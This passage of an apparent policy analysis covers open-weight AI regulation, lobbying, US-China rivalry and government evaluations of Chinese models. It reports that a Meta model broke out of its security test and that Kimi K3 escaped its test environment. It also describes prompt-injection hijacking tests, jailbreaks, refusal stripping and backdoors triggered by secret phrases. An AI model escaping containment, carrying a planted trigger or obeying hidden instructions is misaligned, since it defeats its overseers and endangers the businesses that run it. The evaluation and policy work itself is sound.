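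2. Safety rules cost open developers more than closed ones.
3. Closed developers lobby for such rules.
4. They do so mainly to weaken open competitors.
5. The rules would therefore serve closed developers at the public's expense.

The start-ups' letters show that the first premise is sound, but whether the second holds depends on the rule. A $5 million set of tests would take 10% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 million, but only 0.05% of the revenue of one that earns $10 billion. An open developer may also have to show that its model is safe even without filters or monitoring. Mishcon de Reya agrees that a rich laboratory can bear these costs more easily than a small open-source team, but considers Anthropic's answer, a capability threshold with exemptions for small developers, the right structure. It doubts that AI companies should set the threshold alone.

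Anthropic's June framework exempts most small companies. It covers only developers that have trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and that either have annual AI revenue above $500 million or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了* (陈, 2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, gives these thresholds and counts only five companies that meet both conditions: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. 陈 objects that established companies can adapt at the lowest cost, while later entrants face a high cost of entry. But a newcomer would not face that cost until it was already large. The exemption is more worrying for safety, because a small laboratory could publish a very capable model without meeting the framework's requirements. That fits badly with Amodei's call to test every sufficiently capable model, whoever made it.

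### What the lobbying and campaign records show

The third premise is only partly true, because closed developers don't lobby as a bloc. OpenAI signed the July letter, but Anthropic did not. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI backed and Anthropic opposed an Illinois bill to shield frontier developers from liability for catastrophes, including those with 100 or more deaths or serious injuries. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* describes a similar split over a proposal to make developers hire independent evaluators every four months.

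Most of the lobbying money comes from companies that defend open weights. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* puts 2025 spending at $17.89 million for Amazon, $13.10 million for Alphabet (Google's parent), $9.36 million for Microsoft and $4.9 million for Nvidia, or about $45 million for the four signatories. Anthropic spent $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), and $1.97 million in the second, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more in those six months than in all of 2025, so the four signatories spent at least 12 times as much as Anthropic in 2025.

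Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any big technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). The big companies also employ far more lobbyists. Of the 307 who worked for six leading AI companies in early 2026, Alphabet had 88 and Meta had 86 (Fortune, 2026).

These totals are a poor measure of lobbying on open weights. American disclosure forms list the subjects a company lobbied on, but not which side it took or how much it spent on each. Amazon, for example, also lobbies on warehouses and taxes. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* gives a narrower figure of almost $130 million for AI-related work by Washington lobbyists in 2025. Microsoft, Meta and Google led that spending too, but the figure also includes lobbying on issues such as data centres and jobs.

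Even the trend in lobbying spending is hard to measure. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 23% more than in the second. This implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million, but The Next Web's figures for the same companies add up to $4.4 million. The two counts probably include different payments.

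Election spending is much larger. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI developers, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to political groups before the midterm elections. Some of these groups were super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz have backed super PACs that aim to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who promote them. The two are funding the same campaign against regulation, although OpenAI is a leading closed developer and Andreessen Horowitz is a prominent investor in open models.

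Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". He overlooks Anthropic's spending in favor of regulation, but the evidence fits his claim better than the idea that closed developers are spending to get open models restricted.

### Whether Anthropic's motive is to weaken open models

The fourth premise is the hardest to test, because outsiders can't observe a company's motives. Two of Amodei's three measures would help Anthropic commercially. Chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors, and a crackdown on distillation would make its models harder to copy. The third, compulsory testing, would cost Anthropic money and could delay its releases.

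Anthropic (2025) also endorsed SB 53, which applies to its own models. This counts only slightly in its favour, because SB 53 requires little beyond disclosure, and a company may support a mild law to avoid a strict one. The leaked draft fits that explanation, since it combined narrow federal powers with limits on the states. It suggests the company was anxious to protect itself from government after officials had forced two of its models offline. The draft is poor evidence of a plan to suppress open models, because it would have done little to stop them.

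### What economic models add

Economists have studied rules that reward or require openness. These differ from safety tests, but the results show how companies respond to regulation. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, analysed a developer and a second company that adapts its model. A regulator decides how open a model must be to count as open source, and imposes a cost on any that falls short. The EU's exemption works in roughly this way. The developer will open its model to the required level only if

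cost of staying closed ≥ required openness × net loss from opening fully

Required openness runs from 0 (closed) to 1 (fully open). The developer's net loss from opening a model is the lost revenue plus the cost of preparing a release, minus the gain in reputation and the savings from no longer running the model for customers. If opening fully would cost the developer $70 million and the regulator requires an openness of 0.5, the threshold is $35 million. If the duties cost only $20 million, the developer would pay and stay closed, so the rule would impose a cost without making anything more open.

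Qiu and colleagues found that a well-chosen rule can benefit both the developer of a model and the company adapting it when the original model is weak. When the original model is strong, the rule can at most shift gains from the developer to the other company. If the cost and the required openness are both too high, the developer may not release the model at all. The analysis leaves out safety risks and competition between developers, so it can't show whether safety tests would protect closed companies from open ones.

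*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* models a market in which a competitor arrives after the first developer. The first developer may charge a low fee so that a customer gains experience with its model and stays. If the law requires full openness, the customer can switch more easily, so the developer stops trying to keep the customer and raises its fee before the competitor arrives. The higher fee may discourage the customer from adapting the model. The paper calls this an "openness trap" when the early loss outweighs the later benefit of easier switching. The trap can disappear if the customer's experience is also useful with the competitor's model.

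A law meant to promote openness can therefore do harm, just as a safety law can. But neither analysis supports the fifth premise, because neither compares the cost of safety tests with the harm they might prevent. A rule can also serve the public even if a company profits from it, as laws that require smoke alarms save lives and benefit the companies that make them.

### How much weight a company's motive deserves

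Suppose an official thinks a claim has a 40% chance of being true, then hears it from a company that would make it whether or not it was true. The official's estimate should stay at 40%. The company's interest makes its word worthless as evidence, but is no reason to think the claim is false.

A statement against a company's interest deserves more weight. Say the company would make such a statement with a probability of 60% if it were true and 10% if it were false. The official's estimate should then rise to

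(0.4 × 0.6) ÷ (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 80%

By this reasoning, the July signatories are most believable when they admit that developers cannot control weights after releasing them, and Amodei is most believable when he calls harmless open models a public good. But both statements are also good public relations, so they are somewhat weaker evidence than they first appear.

A lobbyist's motive matters least when outsiders can check the claim. Anthropic has a commercial reason to say that people can strip an open model's safeguards, but academics and government testers have found the same thing. Nvidia, which also has a commercial interest, says that defenders need open models, and Hugging Face did use one in an emergency. Officials should be more careful with claims that depend on private records, such as how much a competitor has copied from a closed model or how many start-ups a ban would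 bankrupt. They can ask Anthropic for its usage logs and the start-ups for their accounts before relying on these claims.

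## How rivalry with China changes the debate

The companies lobbying over open weights face a US government that already supports open models. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for leading open models "founded on American values", because such models could become global standards in business and research. It let developers choose between open and closed release, and directed CAISI to test Chinese models for censorship and agreement with the Communist Party's positions. Özcan and colleagues note that Washington sees advanced open-weight models as geostrategically valuable.

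Most of the capable open-weight models now come from China. Hedlin's *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026) lists GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. In February 2026, Chinese models, open and closed, accounted for more than half of the world's token use for the first time, according to a Chinese business newspaper cited in the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*. This figure may overstate how much depends on Chinese models, because tokens measure the amount of text rather than its value, and cheap models attract bulk work.

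The R Street Institute dates Washington's unease to January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. Each Chinese release since then has strengthened the impression that openness lets an adversary advance cheaply.

A country gains influence when its companies publish model weights, because foreign developers learn its tools, build on its technology and may later buy its paid services. American officials want those gains for the United States and not for China. Their double standard therefore makes sense as a way to gain influence, but much less sense as a way to reduce danger, because criminals and foreign armies can download either country's models. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had adapted one of Meta's Llama models for intelligence work.

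American policy also gave Chinese developers a reason to publish their models' weights. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, describe China's support for open weights as a response to its shortage of computing power, which leading Chinese AI founders say leaves the country about two years behind. Open weights also give Chinese chipmakers models to design for. Whoever downloads a model pays to run it, which, according to IAPP's *China promotes AI sovereignty and open models*, is a practical attraction for a government that can't afford to serve the whole world from its own data centres.

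### The Kimi K3 episode

Moonshot launched K3 on its own platform on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. Within a day K3 had replaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched ranking for frontend coding (programming the parts of a website that users see). It was the first Chinese model to lead that ranking, according to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). The launch came just before a conference in Shanghai at which China founded WAICO, an international AI organisation. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that China's bid to lead AI governance would gain little support without models that people abroad want to use.

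On 22 July, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of covertly copying Fable 5 to build K3, according to Digital Journal's *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI* (2026). *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that the alleged method was large-scale distillation. Stan's *White House* (2026) reports that a White House official also said Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips, and that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, disagreed. Moonshot has not disclosed which chips it used. American officials also threatened the company with sanctions.

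AI researchers soon objected that the distillation claim lacked evidence, and some pointed to K3's own technical innovations, according to *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026).

The American government's order took Fable 5 offline for 18 days in June, and the model came back only about two weeks before K3's launch. Moonshot had little time to distill Fable 5 unless it had begun collecting outputs before the shutdown. Fine-tuning on another model's answers can be quick, as DeepSeek's $10,000 run showed, so Moonshot could have used Fable 5's outputs to improve a nearly finished K3. But two weeks of copying would hardly account for most of the training of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

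The best evidence would be Anthropic's usage records, which might show whether accounts linked to Moonshot had requested answers in bulk. K3's own behaviour is weaker evidence, because the internet is full of text written by chatbots, and a model can learn to respond like another from ordinary training data.

Moonshot published the weights on schedule, five days after the accusation. It also released tools for running the model efficiently (Feng, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*). Nvidia has since added the model to its catalogue, with its own Blackwell chips as the supported hardware.

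### Measures considered and measures taken

Two days before Kratsios spoke, news appeared of a possible ban on American companies using Chinese models, which prompted that month's industry letters. Officials have discussed or adopted several other measures that would restrict different people.

| Measure | Whom or what it restricts | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on business use | American companies that run Chinese models | Reportedly considered in July 2026; a White House official denied one report |
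| Liability for hosts | American companies that offer the models to others | Considered as an executive order in 2026 |
| Security advisory | Nobody; it warns users | Reportedly considered in July 2026 |
| Sanctions | Dealings with Moonshot | Threatened in summer 2026 |
| Entity List | Sales of American goods and technology to a listed company | Committee approved DeepSeek in 2025; not listed as of June 2026 |
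| Procurement ban | The government's own systems | Enacted, including removal of DeepSeek's models from the Pentagon |
| Rule on remote chip access | Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad | In force since November 2026 |

The measures in force thus cover government systems and chips, and the Entity List decision suggests why officials have gone no further. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency committee approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies in 2025, but the administration held off for fear of raising tensions with Beijing. It did so even though a senior State Department official had claimed that DeepSeek had supported China's military and intelligence operations. Trump expected to meet President Xi in November for the third time that year, and told reporters that relations with China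 were "very good". Officials who leave a Chinese model alone may be protecting a trade truce, so their restraint is weak evidence of how dangerous they think the model is.

Listing DeepSeek would also have less effect than many people assume. American suppliers would need a licence to sell to the company, but that requirement wouldn't cover American businesses that download its weights, because they aren't selling it anything.

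The rule on remote access is a more direct attempt to slow Chinese developers. Data centres abroad that serve companies from China, Russia and some other countries must identify the end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need extra licences because American officials see a higher risk of diversion there.

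### American government tests of Chinese models

CAISI has been testing Chinese open-weight models since 2025, and its findings have changed quickly. Its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models found that they lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. In spring 2026 it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier but no longer found a disadvantage on cost. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American model, on five of seven benchmarks. Its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

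For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model's weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. It checked its set-up by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores. For the tests of ability, it switched off the American models' system-level safeguards but left every model's trained refusals in place. The scores below are percentages.

| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
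|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Building attacks on known browser flaws | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive | Hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

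GLM-5.2 looks close to the American models on science questions, but all four models score above 90%, which leaves little room to tell them apart. On software, it trailed GPT-5.5 by about 6 points on the public SWE-bench Verified and by about 36 on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private. The larger gap on the private test is a good reason to distrust claims that rest on public tests alone, though it doesn't prove that Z.AI tuned its model to public tests, because the two tests measure different skills. Z.AI had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding tests, but on its private test CAISI found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6.

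CAISI also tested whether outsiders could hijack a GLM-5.2 agent by hiding instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded. An automated search for new attacks needed more attempts against GLM-5.2 than against other open-weight models, but fewer than against American closed models. A business that wants an agent to read its email could find this reassuring. Security had been one of the weaknesses in the 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek.

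The results on misuse were worse. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers added a known jailbreak. But it never refused any of ten exploit-building tasks that had no obviously criminal purpose, in conversations of up to 300 turns. It seems to recognise bad intentions in a request rather than dangerous work. CAISI describes its results as a lower bound, because it didn't test copies modified to remove the refusals.

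The joint British and American test of K3 was smaller because Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited what the evaluators could run. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. UK AISI and CAISI also counted how often each model achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. K3 achieved this in none of 41 tasks, while the strongest models averaged 20.

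K3 got through an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated company network that AISI had used to test GLM-5.2, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. The evaluators concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

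These hacking results don't settle the dispute over distillation. Fable 5's safeguards would have blocked many answers about exploits, so a developer could have copied its general coding skills without getting its hacking ability.

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs American export controls, so Chinese developers may doubt its neutrality. But anyone with enough computing power can download GLM-5.2 and repeat the tests. The reports' omissions are a more serious shortcoming. The GLM-5.2 assessment has no section on censorship, although the Action Plan asked for such tests, and its hijacking tests cover attacks by outsiders but not flaws that a developer might have planted.

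### Whether restricting American companies would reduce the danger

People who want to restrict Chinese models usually have one of four worries: that anyone might misuse them, that they contain hidden flaws or censorship, that their developers copied American models, or that their success weakens the United States. Politicians often treat these as a single worry, but a rule against American companies using the models would affect each one differently.

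It would do almost nothing to prevent misuse, as Amodei argues in *Our position on open-weights models* (2026), because criminals could still download the models.

Hidden flaws are different, because the businesses that run a model are the likely victims. A developer could train a model to write secure code except when a request contains a secret trigger phrase. Testers could easily miss it. If the trigger could be any sequence of four words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there would be

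50,000^4 = 6.25 × 10^18 possibilities

and trying a million of them a second would take about 200,000 years. Researchers can look for other signs of a trigger, but no test can guarantee that a model has none, and this is as true of an American model as of a Chinese one.

Flaws can also arise by accident. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's R1 wrote seriously flawed code more often when a request mentioned subjects such as Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was probably an unintended effect of the model's political training. A company that checks generated code before using it would catch many of these flaws, whoever made the model.

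Restricting use would help against this danger, but the restrictions needn't cover every company. A planted flaw in power grid software could be disastrous, while one in a tool that drafts advertisements would matter little. Procurement bans already cover government systems, and Congress could place similar restrictions on critical infrastructure. For most other businesses, a warning and good tests are probably enough.

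Censorship calls for even less oversight. It matters when a model answers questions about history, but hardly at all when it sorts invoices. Companies with the weights can also train much of it away. In 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions Chinese censors block.

### Copying and the case for sanctions

Distillation happens before a model is released, so if Moonshot did copy Fable 5, it would have harmed Anthropic just as much by selling K3 only as a service. But publishing the weights spreads the benefits of the copying further, because other developers can then build on K3 without contacting Anthropic.

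A ban on American use could discourage copying only by making it less profitable, and the effect would depend on the model's licence. A company that runs K3 internally pays Moonshot nothing, so Moonshot would lose no income if that company stopped. Moonshot could lose income from large hosts, however, because they need separate agreements with it that sanctions could forbid. Z.AI published GLM-5.3 under the permissive MIT licence, which requires no payment from anyone. If a ban cut off American users, Z.AI would mainly lose publicity and potential customers for its paid services.

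Measures aimed at the copying itself seem more promising. American developers can look for accounts that collect answers in bulk, close them and share their findings with one another. Officials could punish companies when they have evidence against them. CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* reports that the July industry letter also favoured targeted remedies.

The government would therefore need better public evidence than Kratsios's accusation to justify sanctions on Moonshot. Without it, other developers can't tell what conduct is being punished, and might conclude that Moonshot's real offence was to publish a strong model. The claim about banned chips is a separate legal question. If it is true, the remedy is to enforce chip controls, whether or not Moonshot publishes its weights.

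### National advantage

Restricting American companies' use of K3 would do little to prevent Amodei's main fear, military dominance by an authoritarian government. Chip controls address that risk more directly.

Others worry about economic influence. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that the American strategy of focusing on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. A U.S. ban on using Chinese models would protect American developers at home, but the contest Williams describes is global, and foreign companies would keep using the cheaper models.

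The R Street Institute puts GLM-5.2's price at about a fifth of that of leading American models. If an American start-up that spends $200,000 a year on GLM-5.2 lost access to it, the start-up might have to pay around $1 million for a closed American model, while a competitor in Toronto or Seoul kept paying the old price. The extra $800,000 would go to an American AI company, which could spend it on better models, so the country would lose less than the start-up. R Street also says that GLM-5.2 performs within one percentage point of the American leaders. CAISI's results contradict this for hacking and some software work, so the start-up would get a better model in those fields.

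No country can easily keep the benefits of open release to itself. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* explains that supporters of open weights believe publication speeds up the development of all AI systems. If so, Chinese laboratories learn from American releases, and American laboratories learn from K3. A ban on use would deprive American engineers of practice with the strongest open models but would not stop Chinese engineers from studying American ones.

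### Promoting American open models

Congress has also considered competing with Chinese open models instead of banning them. In September 2026 it advanced a bill that would promote the adoption of American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Companies could still choose Chinese models under such a law, so it would raise fewer constitutional problems than a ban.

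Its success would depend on whether there are American models worth adopting. The best American model, Amazon's Ergo, is still well behind Moonshot's K3.1 Pro. Some customers will accept a weaker model to avoid a Chinese one, but a warning label won't change the low prices and good quality that led many start-ups to choose Chinese models.

Hedlin wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority and fears that it will otherwise cede the global ecosystem to China. If businesses abroad adopted an American model whose developer had filtered dangerous biology out of its training data, fewer of them would run models that could help with a pathogen. That would reduce accidents and casual misuse, but it would do little to stop a determined attacker, who can choose the least safe model available from any country.

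The aims of safety and leadership can also conflict. To win back users, an American developer would have to publish a model at least as good as K3.1 Pro. If it published a much better one, it would give attackers abilities that no Chinese release had yet given them. A government that pays for open models should therefore test them, including altered copies, as strictly as it tests Chinese ones. CAISI has the methods and could publish results for both countries' models in the same form.

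### China's own controls

Xi's July speech, which favoured both openness and control, suggested that Chinese officials face a similar choice. Earlier that month, the Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options included barring public release, according to CNAS. Cheung and Wang concluded in August that Beijing was moving towards a tiered system in which basic models could be released freely, frontier models would need security reviews, and the most sensitive models would be limited to domestic use.

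China's government published draft export controls on 16 October that would add 40 technologies to its export catalogue, 23 of them in AI. The draft would prohibit exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence or critical information infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would also prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for discovering vulnerabilities.

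Technology that is already public would be exempt, so K3 and GLM-5.3 could continue to circulate. But AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the ministry also promised simplified licensing for exports of open-source technology, which suggests that a developer might need a licence before publishing a new model that contained restricted technology. American rules have no clear equivalent. The number of models affected would depend on how officials interpret the categories. A general model that finds flaws in order to repair them also discovers vulnerabilities, so under a broad interpretation nearly every strong coding model would need a licence. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) describes a narrower target. If a model's rank decides whether the controls apply, a developer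 might be able to publish it freely once others had overtaken it.

The draft could also encourage developers to keep their weights private, because it does not cover access through APIs, websites and apps. To avoid the licensing process, a company could sell its best model to foreigners as a service and publish only weaker ones. That would give China's government and the developer more control over misuse, and leave foreign users less independent.

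Developers have so far become slightly more cautious without closing their models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.AI released the model in stages, delaying the weights by two weeks. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro on 4 November, during the public consultation on the draft, which ran until 15 November. Webster had suggested in August that the risk of cyberattacks on Chinese interests might at some point lead Beijing to impose controls. AISI considers K3.1 Pro comparable to Mythos 5 in hacking, so either Beijing tolerates more risk than many observers expected or it was still working out its rules.

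Chinese officials could also misjudge which models are too dangerous to release openly. CNAS points out that nobody can yet measure dangerous capabilities reliably, and that a model that passes a badly designed test will spread around the world. In September the two governments set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents with advanced AI. The channel could let one country warn the other about a dangerous model before its weights are public.

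### What other countries stand to lose

Most countries have no frontier developer and depend on American services, Chinese weights or both. The American order against Fable 5 in June showed them the risk of relying on a service. Within days Z.AI released GLM-5.2 and advertised that anyone could run it across borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese company Sakana promoted a model as free from "the risk of export controls". A Lawfare essay treats all three announcements as responses to Washington. According to IAPP, American executives feared that the order would undermine the government's campaign to sell American AI abroad.

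Chinese open-weight models offer more independence, though perhaps less than they seem. Another essay in Lawfare compares them to the subsidised equipment that Chinese companies used to build telephone networks in Africa. Ethiopia needed years, and a second Chinese supplier, to regain some bargaining power over a network it depended on. On this view, giving away weights helps Chinese companies sell the chips, data centres and other technology needed to use them.

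The comparison is only partly right, because a telephone network needs spare parts and maintenance from its maker, while a downloaded model keeps working and can run on any suitable hardware, including American chips. Free Chinese models still encourage the use of Chinese hardware. Alibaba and Huawei both adapted their computing platforms to K3 around the time of its release, and a country that buys those systems to run a free model may find it expensive to switch later. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) advise policymakers to study how people use Chinese models before acting, which would show how often free weights lead to such purchases.

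If China stopped publishing its best models, existing copies would remain but would fall further behind. If nothing better replaced K3.1 Pro, a government that relied on it would go from about three months behind the closed frontier to about 15 within a year. That would hardly matter for translating official documents, but it could matter a great deal for defending a national health service against attackers with newer tools. The think tank CNAS published *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* within weeks of the Chinese draft, which it saw as a possible shift away from China's long support for open weights.

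American restrictions could also hurt these countries. If Washington made cloud companies liable for hosting Chinese models, a hospital in Kenya that used K3 through an American provider might lose access, though Kenya had no say in the decision. To run the model itself, the hospital would need at least 20 expensive chips, and the November rule has already made chips harder to buy in Brazil and four South-East Asian countries. Governments can reduce this risk by keeping their own copies of the weights, testing them for censorship in their own languages and making sure their software can switch between models. They would still depend on others to publish new models.

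## Proposals between unrestricted release and a ban

Most proposals for regulating open-weight models would let developers publish some models freely and put conditions on others. There are five main options, and a law could combine several of them.

| Rule | Trigger | Who decides | If a model fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal tests | Any frontier model, open or closed, is about to launch | Government or approved testers | No launch until the developer fixes it |
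| Tiers | The level of risk that tests find | Safety institutes or the developer | Narrower access, or none |
| Staged release | An ability that defenders need time to prepare for | Usually the developer | A longer wait |
| Safe harbour | A developer wants legal protection | Independent evaluators | Depends on the bargain |
| Defence spending | None | The developer alone decides on release | Nothing happens to the model |

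### Equal tests for open and closed models

MacCarthy wants every frontier model to face the same tests. Meta, for example, plans to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, the successor to the closed model that broke out of its security test. MacCarthy sees no reason to exempt the new model from the old one's tests because of a business decision about the weights. Open models can misbehave too. Security researchers say Kimi K3 also escaped its test environment, though it didn't break into anyone else's systems.

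"The same tests" could mean two things. A regulator could remove every model's safeguards and apply a single pass mark. A closed model with dangerous knowledge would then fail even if its developer could block almost all misuse. Or the regulator could test each model in the form an attacker would get. A hosted model would keep its filters and account checks, while testers would remove an open model's refusals and train it further. The second approach seems fairer because it holds both developers to the same level of danger. But the same model could pass as a service and fail as a download, as it could under a strict reading of the EU's code.

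### Tiers based on demonstrated safety

Özcan and colleagues, of the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, propose that developers open a model only as far as they can show is safe. National safety institutes such as AISI would develop the risk thresholds and test methods, with help from specialists in fields like chemical weapons. AISI already works on "safety cases", in which a developer sets out precise claims about a model's safety and the evidence for each.

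Most models could still be fully open. If a frontier model exceeded a threshold but was valuable to science, only researchers whose credentials had been checked could download it, much as UK Biobank shares medical data. Other people could use it in a sandbox, an isolated system where they can run experiments without receiving the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too capable for any tier.

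Restricted downloads are riskier than they look, because one leak makes the weights public. If 500 researchers have the file and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 39%

At 1 in 100 each, a leak is almost certain. Meta's LLaMA leaked within days of going to approved researchers, which suggests that the risk is realistic. For a model that would do serious harm if it became public, the sandbox is a much better choice, even though it rules out some research.

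The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.AI, sorts models into three zones:

| Zone | Risk | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even after others modify the model | Full publication of the weights |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with safeguards | In stages, to vetted users, or as a service |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspended until a new evaluation |

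Tse and colleagues place a model by considering three things that add to the danger: where people will use it, who might misuse it, and what an altered copy could do. They weigh these against society's resilience, meaning its ability to withstand and recover from harm, and reach an overall judgement rather than a score. They assume a skilled and well-funded attacker, because one such team can strip a model's safeguards and share the altered model with people who could not have done it themselves.

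Including resilience makes sense, since better screening of DNA orders would make the same model less dangerous. But the framework refers to the resilience of "the receiving society", and published weights reach every society at once. For a danger that crosses borders, such as a pandemic, the developer should judge the model against the least prepared countries.

The framework also scales testing to how a model compares with closed ones. A release beyond the closed frontier would get the most intensive tests and an outside audit, while one well below it would need only light checks. This approach works only while the closed frontier is fairly safe. If closed models can already help novices make a pathogen, a model some way behind them might still be able to. Tse and colleagues partly address this by asking developers to review the cumulative effect of releases and to repeat tests whenever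 a model's training data, design, available tools or form of release changes.

The framework's main weakness is that the developer decides which zone its model belongs in, and a company has little reason to put its best model in the red zone. The framework even presents Z.AI's own release of GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice. The safety institutes that Özcan and colleagues would involve have less to lose from a strict decision than the developer does.

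### Staged release

A delay gives defenders time to use a model before attackers can. How much it helps depends on how fast they work. Suppose that a new model can find 10,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and that defenders with early access repair 20% of the remaining flaws each month. After *t* months, the number left is

10,000 × 0.8^*t*

A two-week delay, like the one before Z.AI published GLM-5.3, would leave about 8,900 flaws unrepaired. Three months would leave 5,120 and six months about 2,600. Developers would repair 2,000 flaws in the first month but only about 650 in the sixth, so each extra month achieves less while costing the model's developer about as much. On these figures, two weeks is too short and a year is probably too long, though real repair rates will vary widely between products such as browsers and hospital equipment.

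Staged release helpfully avoids the need to agree on a pass mark in advance. While the model is available only to partners and paying customers, the developer can watch what people do with it and may find a danger that its tests missed. But this is useful only if the developer is prepared to cancel the last stage, because otherwise staging only delays publication.

### Safe harbours

The Manhattan Institute proposes a safe harbour from antitrust law for the leading American laboratories. They want Congress to let them work together against theft and distillation, because competitors who cooperate risk being accused of conspiring against their customers. In return for that protection, the institute would require them to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model had passed independent risk evaluations. It argues that businesses choose Chinese models partly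 because American open releases are occasional and hard to plan around.

This is the only one of the five rules designed to produce more open releases. But it gives a laboratory that would rather keep its weights private a reason to want its model to fail the safety tests, because the laboratory could then keep the antitrust protection without publishing anything. Congress could prevent this by requiring the laboratory to publish a weaker or filtered model if the original fails.

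The safe harbour discussed earlier would instead protect developers from liability if they met certain conditions. A developer that didn't meet them could still publish, but without that protection. Regulators should update the conditions every year or so to keep up with research, and the protection should cover only releases made under the current ones.

### Spending on defences

Governments could also leave release decisions to developers and spend money on making society harder to attack. In October 2026 Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles under which government and industry would work together on "defensive AI" against cyberattacks, and the federal government would help states and cities protect essential services. Her plan, described in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*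 (2026), combines this spending with safety standards. Tse and colleagues propose public education about misinformation and compulsory checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

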